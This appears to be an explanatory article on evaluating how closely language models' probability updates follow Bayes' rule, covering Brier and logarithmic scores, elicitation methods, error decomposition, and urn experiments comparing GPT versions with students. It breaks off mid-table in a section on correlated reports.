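# How closely language models' probability updates match Bayes' rule, measured by the Brier score

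## Bayesian updating and the ways to obtain a probability from a language model

Bayesian updating is the revision of a probability by Bayes' rule, a theorem that determines how much new evidence should change it. Large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce probabilities and revise them. For example, a model may give a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, then raise it to 90% when the user adds that a forecaster predicts rain. The change is in the right direction, but whether it is the right size depends on how reliable the forecaster is. It also depends on what the two numbers represent, since a program that predicts text can write "90%" for reasons that have little to do with the chance of rain.

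### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. The whole rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

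The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. For a positive medical test result, it is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

Suppose the forecaster is right 80% of the time on both wet and dry days. She then predicts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days, so her prediction of rain has a likelihood ratio of 4. A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying by 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The model that gave 90% over-updated, meaning it raised its probability too much. Its answer would be correct if the forecaster were right 90% of the time. A model that gave 65% would be under-updating, because it raised its probability too little.

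The forecaster's report raises a prior of 20% by 30 points, to 50%, but raises a prior of 95% by only 3.7 points, to 98.7%. Percentage points are therefore a poor unit for the strength of an update, and many researchers prefer log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale Bayes' rule is addition, and the report adds about 1.39 (in natural logarithms) whatever the prior. The jump from 50% to 90% added 2.20, roughly 1.6 times what the report justified.

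Further evidence works the same way, with each posterior serving as the next prior, provided the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the hypothesis. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states this condition for the results of a series of experiments. If a second forecaster with the same record agrees with the first after working from her own data, her report should raise the probability from 80% to 94%. If she only repeats what the first one said, her report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 80%. So a model that reads two reports and stays at 80% has not necessarily under-updated, because the prompt may not have made clear whether the second report was independent of the first.

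### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those commonly used for yes-or-no questions.

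Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, writing down whatever would score well instead of what they expected. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do this. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and lower scores are better. (Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so for them higher is better.) If the chance of rain is 80%, a report of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, a report of 90% has 0.17, and a report of 100% has 0.20. Scoring by the plain distance between report and outcome, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration, because the expected score would be 0.32 for a report of 80% but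 only 0.20 for a report of 100%.

Updating to 90% when the evidence supported 80% raises the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.17. This excess Brier score of 0.01 is small, which matters when choosing a measuring method.

Many studies of LLMs instead report calibration, which is whether, for example, about 30% of the events to which a model gives 30% happen. Calibration is useful to know, but it can't show that updates are right. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. Someone who wrote 30% on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated while ignoring all evidence about the weather, and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, against 0.19 for the real forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about forecasts that only repeat the historical average. These are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread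 their probability too widely.

### What kind of model, and how it runs

An LLM produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives. Most models then go through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests in a chat format as an assistant.

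Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which penalises the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is a reason to expect a pretrained-only model's token probabilities to track real frequencies, at least in text like its training data. The argument is weaker after instruction tuning, which changes the training text and often the objective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports consistent results. Pretrained-only models were mostly well calibrated when they answered immediately, and later training could worsen their calibration. Studies of pretrained-only models and studies of chat assistants may therefore reach different conclusions about "LLMs" without contradicting each other.

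Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Filbry and colleagues treat the mode as a difference in how much computation the model can do. When it is off, the model has only the processing that produces the digits of its answer, but when it is on, the model can use as many tokens as it needs to write down the prior odds, multiply by 4 and convert the result back to a percentage.

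### Four ways to obtain the probability

Elicitation means getting a probability out of a model. The easiest way is to ask for a number, called a verbalised probability. This works on any model, including those that run only on a company's servers. It assumes that the number reflects whatever the model's other outputs also depend on, and not just which numbers tend to appear in such sentences. Earlier work cited by Jhang (2026) in *Hearsay or Fact?* gives reason to doubt this, since most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100% and most were multiples of five. This is a problem for studies of updating because a model that starts at 100% cannot move up when supporting evidence arrives. One remedy uses the fact that digits are tokens too. When a model writes "95", the method in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages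 over the digits it might have written in place of the 9 and the 5, which gives a finer number.

Researchers with access to the model's output distribution can use token probabilities instead of a probability the model writes out. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D at the start of the answer and rescale them to add up to 1, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does. This method assumes that the probability of writing an answer equals the probability that the answer is true, but the probability of writing "yes" also depends on phrasing, format and the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed, varied only the text before it, and got very different token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out another problem in reasoning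 mode, where the probability of the first token is not the probability of the answer the model reaches after several paragraphs of working.

Another approach is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. If 80 runs out of 100 end in "rain", the probability is 80%. This assumes that variation between runs mirrors uncertainty about the world. The assumption fails outright at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes its most probable token and the runs hardly vary. For a one-token answer at the standard temperature, the count only approximates the token probability, so the extra runs are mainly useful when the model writes something before answering. With only ten runs and a true frequency of 80%, chance alone adds 0.016 to the average squared error, more than the 0.01 added by over-updating to 90% in the rain example. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample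 from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that tuned models sample from a target distribution less accurately than their pretrained versions do, so a lopsided count may reflect poor sampling rather than the model's uncertainty about rain.

Researchers can also infer a probability from a model's choices, classically from its bets. Under the usual assumption, stated by Filbry and colleagues, an agent that gives an event probability q should pay up to q for a contract worth 1 if the event happens, and should sell that contract for q or more. A model that buys at 0.85 and refuses at 0.92 therefore has a probability between those two prices, provided its choices follow the payoffs. Inference is harder outside betting, because a choice reflects preferences as well as probabilities. If a model recommends treating a patient whose chance of disease is 10%, it may be overestimating that chance,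 or it may be weighting a missed case at least nine times as heavily as a needless treatment. The recommendation alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, regard any particular assumption about an LLM's preferences as hard to justify. They test a weaker condition, that the model's choice should carry no further information about the true outcome once the stated probability is known. If the choice does carry more, the stated probability omits some of the information reflected in the choice.

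None of the four methods gives access to a belief in the sense that a person has one. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) call stated probabilities "behavioral commitments" and make no claim about what underlies them. That seems the right starting point, because two outputs can be inconsistent with each other regardless of what produced them.

### Two kinds of reference

A researcher needs the correct posterior to judge whether a model updated too much or too little. Jhang's study measured how far models' probabilities moved after a single sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening a hypothesis. The annotations gave the direction of the update but not its size, so Jhang did not claim that the models under-updated or over-updated.

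An exact reference is a posterior computed from a fully specified problem whose true probabilities are known, as in the rain example. Filbry and colleagues built a more elaborate problem from invented classes of protein, with a fixed prior over the classes and fixed probabilities for the result of every experiment. The model receives all of these in its prompt, so missing information cannot explain a wrong posterior. Such problems are artificial, since few questions that people ask a chatbot include the likelihoods.

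A self-consistent reference uses the model's own numbers instead. Atwell and colleagues elicit the probability of a hypothesis X, the probability of the evidence E if X is true, the probability of E if X is false, and, separately, the probability of X given E. They compare the last of these with

P(E|X) × P(X) / [P(E|X) × P(X) + P(E|not X) × (1 − P(X))]

which is Bayes' rule again, written in probabilities instead of odds. The method needs no known answer, so they can apply it to moral judgements and to predictions of how a conversation will end.

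An answer can be correct by one reference and wrong by the other. Suppose a model starts at 50%, reads the forecaster's report without being given her record, and moves to 80%, which is the correct posterior given her real record. If the same model, in separate prompts, puts the chance of such a report at 60% before a wet day and 30% before a dry one, those figures imply a likelihood ratio of 2 and a posterior of 67%, so the model over-updated relative to its own estimates. A model can also be self-consistent but wrong about the forecaster, for example if it starts at 50%, puts the chances at 90% and 10%, and then answers 90%. The self-consistent reference is also affected by errors in each elicited number used to compute it, so a mismatch may come from an inaccurate likelihood as easily as from a bad posterior.

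### Explanations for a departure from Bayes' rule

The model in the earlier example wrote 90% when the answer was 80%. Researchers have several explanations for such a gap, and the 90% alone is consistent with all of them.

The explanation most people think of for a departure from Bayes' rule is faulty inference, where the model has the right prior and likelihoods but combines them badly. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. One form is base-rate neglect, which in the rain example would mean answering 80% even when the prior was 20% and the correct posterior 50%. Another is conservatism, which means updating too little. A less serious explanation is that the model can do the calculation, but not in the few tokens it had before answering. In that case, switching on reasoning mode should close most of the gap.

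A model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still give a wrong probability because its beliefs about the world are mistaken. For example, a model may assume that a forecaster is right 90% of the time, perhaps because its training text described better forecasters. If that forecaster predicts an event the model had put at 50%, the model will correctly update to 90%. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker may hold such inaccurate beliefs "in good faith". The obvious check is to state the forecaster's record in the prompt, though a model may still fail to use the figure.

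The remaining explanation is faulty measurement, in which the error comes from how the researcher obtained the number. The model may have rounded 84% up to 90%, or the wording of the prompt may have shifted the token probabilities. Yamin and colleagues raise a more troubling possibility, that later training leads a model to write systematically distorted probabilities while its decisions depend on something else. If so, correcting the written number would not change the decisions.

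## What the Brier score shows about an update, and what it hides

In the rain example, reporting 90% when the evidence supported 80% added 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Deriving the general formula for this increase shows which updating mistakes raise the score and which leave it unchanged.

In a slightly harder problem, the prior chance of rain is 0.5. Two forecasters work independently, each is right 65% of the time on wet and dry days alike, and both predict rain. Each prediction has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so the posterior odds are 1.86 × 1.86 ≈ 3.45 to 1 and the exact posterior is 0.775. A model given this problem answers 0.90.

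### Bayes risk and excess

Let b be the exact posterior, q the model's report and Y the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Rain comes with probability b and gives a score of (1 − q)². A dry day comes with probability 1 − b and gives a score of q². The expected Brier score is therefore

E[(q − Y)²] = b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = q² − 2bq + b

Adding and subtracting b² turns this into

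E[(q − Y)²] = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The term b(1 − b) is the Bayes risk. It does not contain q, so no choice of q can lower it. The term (q − b)² is the excess Brier score, which is zero when q equals b and positive otherwise. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the same algebra to prove that the Brier score is strictly proper. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses the excess to score language models on problems built from reports that also have a reliability of 0.65.

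The answer of 0.90 has an expected Brier score of 0.190, of which 0.174 is Bayes risk and 0.016 is excess. More than nine-tenths of the score therefore comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and even a perfect Bayesian would have an expected score of 0.174.

A model that ignored both forecasters and stayed at 0.5 would have an excess of 0.076, compared with 0.016 for the answer of 0.90, so that answer avoids about four-fifths of the loss from not updating. *Prescribed Bayesian Efficiency under Lifetime Adjustment Costs* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a comparable case with weaker evidence. If every bias of a coin is equally likely and the first toss is heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3, and staying at 1/2 gives an excess of 1/36, or about 0.028.

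Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because the Bayes risk depends on the questions. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports a best score of 0.091 for forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 0.165 on questions drawn from the news. The first score may be lower only because the trials were easier to predict.

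The derivation also uses b as the chance of rain even after we know q, which is valid only if q carries no information about Y beyond what is in the prompt. Shao and colleagues state this condition as independence of q and Y given the prompt. Their problems meet it because a program draws the outcome from known probabilities and the prompt never contains that outcome.

Questions about real events can violate the condition that the model's report q and the outcome Y have zero covariance. Suppose a model read each day's weather report during training, and reports 1 for wet days and 0 for dry ones. Its Brier score is 0, well below the Bayes risk, while the formula predicts about 0.35 because it leaves out the term −2Cov(q, Y). Turtel and colleagues guard against this by giving models only news published before a cutoff date and asking about events that resolved later. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov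 collect forecasts on prediction markets that are still open.

### Different mistakes with the same score

Squaring q − b removes its sign. Suppose another model answers 0.65 because it averages the two forecasters' probabilities, both 0.65, when it should multiply their odds. Its excess is 0.016, the same to three decimal places as for the answer of 0.90, although this model under-updated and the other over-updated. Researchers can easily fix this by reporting the sign of q − b along with the score.

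A harder problem is that different errors can lead a model to answer 0.90. In log-odds, the correct prior of 0.5 is 0 and each of the two predictions of rain adds 0.62, so the exact posterior is 1.24, while 0.90 is 2.20. A model that started from a prior of about 0.72 (0.96 in log-odds) and added exactly 1.24 would answer 0.90. So would a model that started from the correct prior and gave the evidence about 1.8 times its proper weight. The excess is 0.016 in both cases, even though the model with the wrong prior updated perfectly.

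The remedy is to ask for a probability before the evidence as well. Let q₀ be that earlier report, π the correct prior and LR the likelihood ratio of all the evidence. Then

log-odds(q) − log-odds(b) = [log-odds(q₀) − log-odds(π)] + [log-odds(q) − log-odds(q₀) − log LR]

The bracket with π in it is the prior error, and the bracket with LR in it is the update error. Applied to the two-forecaster problem, the split looks like this:

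| Report before evidence | Report after evidence | Prior error | Update error | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.900 | 0 | +0.96 | 0.016 |
| 0.723 | 0.900 | +0.96 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.500 | 0.650 | 0 | −0.62 | 0.016 |
| 0.350 | 0.775 | −0.62 | +0.62 | 0 |

The model that starts at 0.35 treats two predictions as if they were three. Its errors cancel and it gives the exact posterior, so a perfect score on one problem does not show that a model updated correctly. Such errors usually stop cancelling when the prior and the strength of the evidence vary.

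Varying the prior also helps reveal base-rate neglect. A prior of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so ignoring it causes no error. If the prior is 0.25 and both forecasters predict rain, the exact posterior is 0.53. A model that ignores the prior still answers 0.775, and its excess Brier score is now 0.058. Shao and colleagues use priors of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and fit the log-odds of the answers with separate weights for the prior and the evidence, so they can detect this neglect.

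The split doesn't show what caused the update error, which can come from missed evidence, non-Bayesian updating, faulty elicitation or wrong likelihoods. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the first three as separate causes. Rounding can also distort updates measured in log-odds, especially near 0 or 1. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 in log-odds, while moving from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04.

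The Brier score has the opposite weakness, since it barely registers errors in weighing evidence when the exact posterior is near 0 or 1. With the same update error of 0.96, a model answers 0.72 when the exact posterior is 0.5, which gives an excess of 0.050. When the exact posterior is 0.98, it answers 0.992 and the excess is only 0.00015. A model can therefore get very different average scores on two test sets even though it misweighs the evidence equally in both. Sun and colleagues give a similar warning about their measure of decision losses, which they compare only within tasks that keep the same distribution of posteriors.

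Over many problems, another way to take the score apart is the decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply to AI forecasters. It groups forecasts by the probability stated and writes the average Brier score as

uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Reliability is the squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is high when the forecasts separate days when it usually rains from days when it usually doesn't.

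Over many days, the two forecasters sometimes agree and sometimes disagree. A model that counts evidence 1.8 times answers 0.90, 0.50 or 0.10. Its average excess is 0.0085, all of it reliability error, because its three answers sort the days as well as the exact posteriors do. A model that reads only one forecaster answers 0.65 or 0.35. It is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 65% of the days when it answers 0.65, but its average excess is 0.0188, all of it due to lost resolution.

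### Answers that vary from run to run

So far q has been a fixed number. If a model gives different answers to the same prompt, with mean m, its average excess is

(m − b)² + Var(q)

Suppose half of a model's answers are 0.70 and half are 0.85. Their mean is 0.775, almost exactly b, but their variance is 0.075², so the model has an excess of about 0.006, more than a third of the excess of a model that always answers 0.90.

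Many models' forecasts vary less than this. In the cancer trial forecasts of *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, repeated runs had a median standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score. But the median hid a serious problem with DeepSeek, whose forecast jumped between 0% and 100% across six runs for 21% of the trials in the subset with repeated runs. A forecast that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a variance of 0.25, the largest possible.

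Averaging several answers reduces this part of the excess. The mean of K independent answers has variance Var(q)/K, so averaging ten answers in the example reduces 0.0056 to 0.0006. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) relies on the same fact, that an averaged forecast has a better Brier score than the separate forecasts do on average, and found a large improvement from simple averaging. Averaging does not reduce (m − b)², so a model that answers 0.90 every time still has an excess of 0.016 after a thousand runs.

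Averaging a model's answers also changes what the study measures. Someone who asks the model once gets 0.70 or 0.85, not the average of 0.775. Whether to average depends on whether the study is about the answers people receive or a steadier tendency behind them, and papers don't always make clear which.

Scoring each answer and then averaging the scores keeps the penalty for variation between answers, and the extra runs only make the estimate more precise. Averaging the answers before scoring removes most of that penalty. Turtel and colleagues scored five answers per question separately, while Sun and colleagues averaged five answers and compared the result with the exact posterior. Each of the five prompts in the Sun study listed the same data in a different order, so averaging also removed much of the effect of order.

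Running a model more times on the same questions cannot replace adding questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance of a score into a part from sampling the questions and a part from sampling the model's answers. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the second part.

Researchers also have to choose a scale for measuring error. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also splits error into variation across repeats and a stable error that remains after averaging, but on a log-ratio scale. On that scale the average of 0.70 and 0.85 is 0.784 rather than 0.775, so a model that gives those two answers and has no stable error in probabilities has a small one in log-odds.

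Two models with almost the same Brier score can differ in how much of it is noise. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model with different proper scoring rules as the reward. The copy trained on the Brier score reached 0.1648 and the copy trained on the logarithmic score reached 0.1653, both down from 0.1861 before training. They used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias, more information about the outcome and less noise. The Brier-trained copy improved mainly by gaining information, while lower noise accounted for a larger share of the other copy's improvement. The difference appeared again when they repeated the training with three random seeds. These components are estimates that depend on the statistical model, but they matter in practice because a user can remove noise by averaging forecasts, which doesn't add missing information.

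### Realised outcomes instead of exact posteriors

Researchers who know b can calculate the excess of 0.016 in the two-forecaster problem directly, and they need only one answer from the model if it always answers 0.90. If they have only outcomes, they must estimate the excess from whether each day was wet or dry, which is much harder.

The efficient way to compare the model with the ideal Bayesian is to score both on the same days and take the difference. On a wet day, the model that answered 0.90 does better than the Bayesian by 0.041, because its exaggerated forecast was closer to the outcome. On a dry day it does worse by 0.209. On average the model does worse by 0.016, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.104, nearly seven times as large. A conventional test needs about 350 such days to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level. For a model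 that answers 0.80, whose average excess is 0.0006, it needs about 8,900.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov similarly calculated that, for AI agents competing against market prices, detecting a Brier score advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. Few studies of updating have that many independent real events, so a finding of "no significant difference from Bayes" on a hundred outcomes is very weak evidence that a model's updates match Bayes' rule.

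Outcomes are still useful for comparing two models, or two prompts, on the same questions, because the Bayes risk is the same for both and cancels out of the difference between their scores. Shao and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore estimate how much an instruction helps a model from labelled cases, without knowing b. They can't use this method to estimate how far either version is from the ideal.

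Another option is to use a market price as a stand-in for the true probability. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares prices with outcomes in a simulation. As estimates of the hidden probability, outcomes have low bias and high variance, while prices have high bias and low variance. Prices were more reliable when data were scarce, but outcomes became more reliable as the number of questions grew. An exact posterior has neither problem, which is the main reason to use artificial tasks to measure updates.

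### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, here taken as a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Its excess over the ideal Bayesian is the KL divergence,

b ln(b/q) + (1 − b) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − q)]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and for the answer of 0.90 it is about 0.066. Tammet, Järv and Draheim explain the divergence through betting in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). A gambler at even odds splits all her money between rain and no rain in proportion to her probabilities, and the divergence is the growth she gives up on each bet. After ten bets like this one, a gambler who used 0.90 would typically have about half as much money as one who used 0.775.

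Under both scores, b is the best report, but the penalties for other reports differ. The answers 0.65 and 0.90 had the same excess Brier score, but the excess logarithmic score for 0.65 is 0.037 nats, a little over half the excess for 0.90. The difference grows near 0 and 1. If the exact posterior is 0.10, reports of 0.199 and 0.001 are equally far from it, so both have an excess Brier score of 0.0098, but their excess logarithmic scores (KL divergences) are 0.036 and 0.37 nats.

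This sensitivity is useful if the difference between one in ten and one in a thousand matters. It is a problem when a model gives a probability of 0 or 1, because one such answer that turns out wrong makes the average penalty infinite. This is a practical concern, since DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the cancer trials in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*.

The usual fix is to clip extreme reports to a fixed bound. Tammet and colleagues clip at one in a million. Turtel and colleagues clip at one in a thousand, which caps the penalty at about 6.9 nats. The result can depend mostly on the bound. A model that answers 1.00 in the two-forecaster problem has an excess of 1.02 nats with a bound of one in a thousand and 2.57 nats with a bound of one in a million. Its excess Brier score is 0.051 with either bound. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification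 Evaluation* (2025) also proves that clipping makes the score no longer strictly proper. With a bound of one in a thousand, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.0002 gets the same score for any report below 0.001.

The Brier score seems the safer default for probabilities that a chatbot writes out, which are often round and sometimes exactly 0% or 100%. The KL divergence is more informative for token probabilities, where small values are real outputs of the model and rounding is less of a problem.

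### What a small excess costs in a decision

People use probabilities to make decisions, and an excess of 0.016 gives little idea of how much worse a wrong probability makes those decisions. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert cancels if the reported chance of rain is above a threshold c. She loses c if she cancels on a dry day and 1 − c if she goes ahead on a wet day. Cancelling is then the better choice exactly when the true chance of rain is above c.

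Now add up her losses over every possible threshold from 0 to 1. On a dry day, a report of q makes her cancel needlessly at every threshold below q, and the integral of c from 0 to q is q²/2. On a wet day, she goes ahead wrongly at every threshold above q, and the integral of 1 − c from q to 1 is (1 − q)²/2. In both cases the total is half the Brier score, so

(q − Y)² = 2 ∫₀¹ (loss at threshold c) dc

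*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this representation to work by Shuford and others in 1966. Gneiting and Raftery give a general version, due to Mark Schervish, in which every reasonably well-behaved proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of these threshold losses, with weights that depend on the score. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5, which is why the score penalizes confident wrong forecasts so heavily.

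Reporting 0.90 when the exact posterior is 0.775 changes the organiser's decision only if her threshold lies between those two numbers. At a threshold of 0.5 she cancels either way, so the error does no harm. At a threshold of 0.88 she cancels when she should have gone ahead, and her expected loss is 0.198, more than double the 0.093 she would have had with the exact posterior. The excess Brier score of 0.016 comes from averaging the large losses in this narrow band of thresholds with zero loss everywhere else.

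Tammet and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Two sources with independent evidence each gave a probability that an answer was faulty, and a rule combined the two probabilities to decide whether to send the answer for human review. When review cost half as much as releasing a faulty answer, which put the threshold for review at one half, averaging the probabilities did exactly as well as the correct method of multiplying the odds. When review cost a fifth as much as releasing a faulty answer, averaging raised the avoidable cost from 0.165 to 0.182, about 10%. Testing the two rules only at a threshold of one half would have missed this difference.

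If researchers know the decision threshold, they can measure the loss at that threshold. Sun and colleagues do this at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, calculating what a decision maker would lose by acting on the model's reported probability instead of the exact posterior. Researchers who know only roughly where the threshold lies can choose a score that gives more weight to that region. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a family of scores with adjustable weights for AI agents that state their chance of completing a task. Putting more weight on low thresholds increases the penalty for an agent that overstates its chances on a task it then fails, an error that can delay a person from taking over.

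Several people with different decision thresholds may also use the same probability. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) shows that weighting the thresholds by their average importance across users may not give a good guarantee for the worst-off user. It derives the weights that give the best such guarantee within a fixed budget. In experiments on synthetic data, these weights improved the guarantee, but the models trained with them did not always perform better.

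## Single-step problems with stated probabilities

The most direct tests of updating are problems in which the prompt gives the prior, the likelihoods and one batch of evidence, and the model gives one answer. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, failed most of these problems. By late 2026, the best models tested solved harder ones to within a tenth of a percentage point, while one cheap model of the same generation did about as badly as if it had ignored the evidence.

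### Balls in cages

Economists and psychologists have long used balls in urns to test whether people follow Bayes' rule. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave the same tasks to three versions of ChatGPT. One task comes from experiments by Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether in the 1990s. Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B holds three of each. The experimenter rolls a ten-sided die to pick a cage, draws six balls from it with replacement, and asks the subject which cage they came from.

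In one trial, a roll of 1 to 3 means cage A and anything higher means cage B, and the draws are three N and three G. The probability of such a sequence is (2/3)³ × (1/3)³ = 8/729 from cage A and (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 from cage B, so the likelihood ratio is 0.70. The prior odds for cage A are 3 to 7, so the posterior odds are 0.30 to 1, or a 23% probability.

The other task comes from Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2009). Their subjects saw between zero and four balls and stated a probability instead of choosing a cage. A second lottery set the payment so that subjects earned the most on average by reporting what they believed. A subject who believes Π and reports p loses an expected (p − Π)²/2 of the prize, which is half the excess Brier score.

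Mu and colleagues judged both tasks by efficiency, which is the subject's probability of picking the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's. For stated probabilities, they assumed the subject would pick the cage it rated more likely. Unlike simple agreement with the Bayesian choice, efficiency penalises mistakes in clear cases more than mistakes in close ones. Random guessing also scores high. In El-Gamal and Grether's California experiments, a perfect Bayesian picks the right cage only 70% of the time, so tossing a coin scores 71%.

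| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cage: efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Choosing a cage: agreement with Bayes | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Stating a probability: efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Stating a probability: agreement with Bayes | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |

GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance when it had to state a probability. Over two years, new versions of ChatGPT improved to slightly above the average student, although the best group of students in the cage task, which scored 99.5%, still beat GPT-4o. In a limited test, OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 reached an efficiency close to 100%.

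The written answers explain much of the improvement. Mu and colleagues prompted the models to reason in steps, then had o3-mini grade 500 answers from each version, with a human check on 50 of them. GPT-3.5 left out the prior in 82% of its answers. In the trial above, one of its answers worked out 8/729 and 1/64, never mentioned the die, wrongly said 8/729 was larger and chose cage A. GPT-4 left out the prior in only 1.4% of answers but still got the posterior wrong in 72%, mostly because it had miscalculated the likelihood. GPT-4o got the posterior wrong in 22%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore in the algebra, though some came at the last step. In one answer, GPT-4o correctly gave cage A a posterior of 2612736/4200459, which is 0.62, and then chose cage B.

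Mu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had become "nearly perfectly Bayesian". That seems too strong for a model that got the posterior wrong in more than a fifth of its graded answers. Such errors don't necessarily lower efficiency, because a model that gives 55% when the posterior is 90% still picks the likelier cage.

The human data contain a good example. Mu and colleagues fitted the subjects' stated probabilities with

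log-odds(q) = β₀ + β₁ log LR + β₂ log-odds(prior) + noise

where a Bayesian has β₀ = 0, β₁ = β₂ = 1 and no noise. About 45% of Holt and Smith's laboratory subjects had weights that the test could not distinguish from a Bayesian's, but their answers were noisy. The rest gave the prior too much weight and were steadier. The second group was slightly more efficient, at 97% against 95%, despite its biased probabilities. Mu and colleagues recognise the problem, and prove that only the exact posterior gives the best decision under every possible payoff.

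Mu and colleagues' findings about people also changed between drafts, while those about ChatGPT stayed nearly the same. In the first version, dated February 2025, they called Bayes' rule the single best model of human choices. In the December revision, they firmly reject the hypothesis that people's choices follow the rule and report that only a minority of subjects have Bayesian beliefs.

### Reports that share a source

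Balls drawn with replacement are independent, so each draw counts in full as evidence. Evidence outside the laboratory is rarely independent. For example, two news stories may both rely on one press release, and a reader who treats them as independent counts the press release twice. This double counting matters for language models because people now use them to combine search results or messages from other AI agents, which often share a source.

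As with the rain forecasters, an independent report adds its full weight of evidence and a copy adds none. Shao and colleagues designed their problems to test intermediate cases, where a second report from the same source adds some evidence, but less than the first did. Each problem, which they call a world, starts with a hidden state of 0 or 1 and a prior of 25%, 50% or 75% that it is 1. Two sources each take a reading of the state, and each reading is correct with probability a. Each source then issues three reports of its reading, and each report has its own chance e of stating the opposite. The model receives the six reports and their sources, but not the readings.

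Any single report is right with probability

r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and Shao and colleagues fix r at 0.65 throughout. What they vary is the dependence δ, the correlation between one report from a source being right and another from the same source being right. The two requirements determine a and e:

e = [1 − √(1 − 4(1 − δ)r(1 − r))]/2 and a = (r − e)/(1 − 2e)

| Dependence δ | Source right (a) | Report garbled (e) | Worth of three agreeing reports |
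|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 3.00 |
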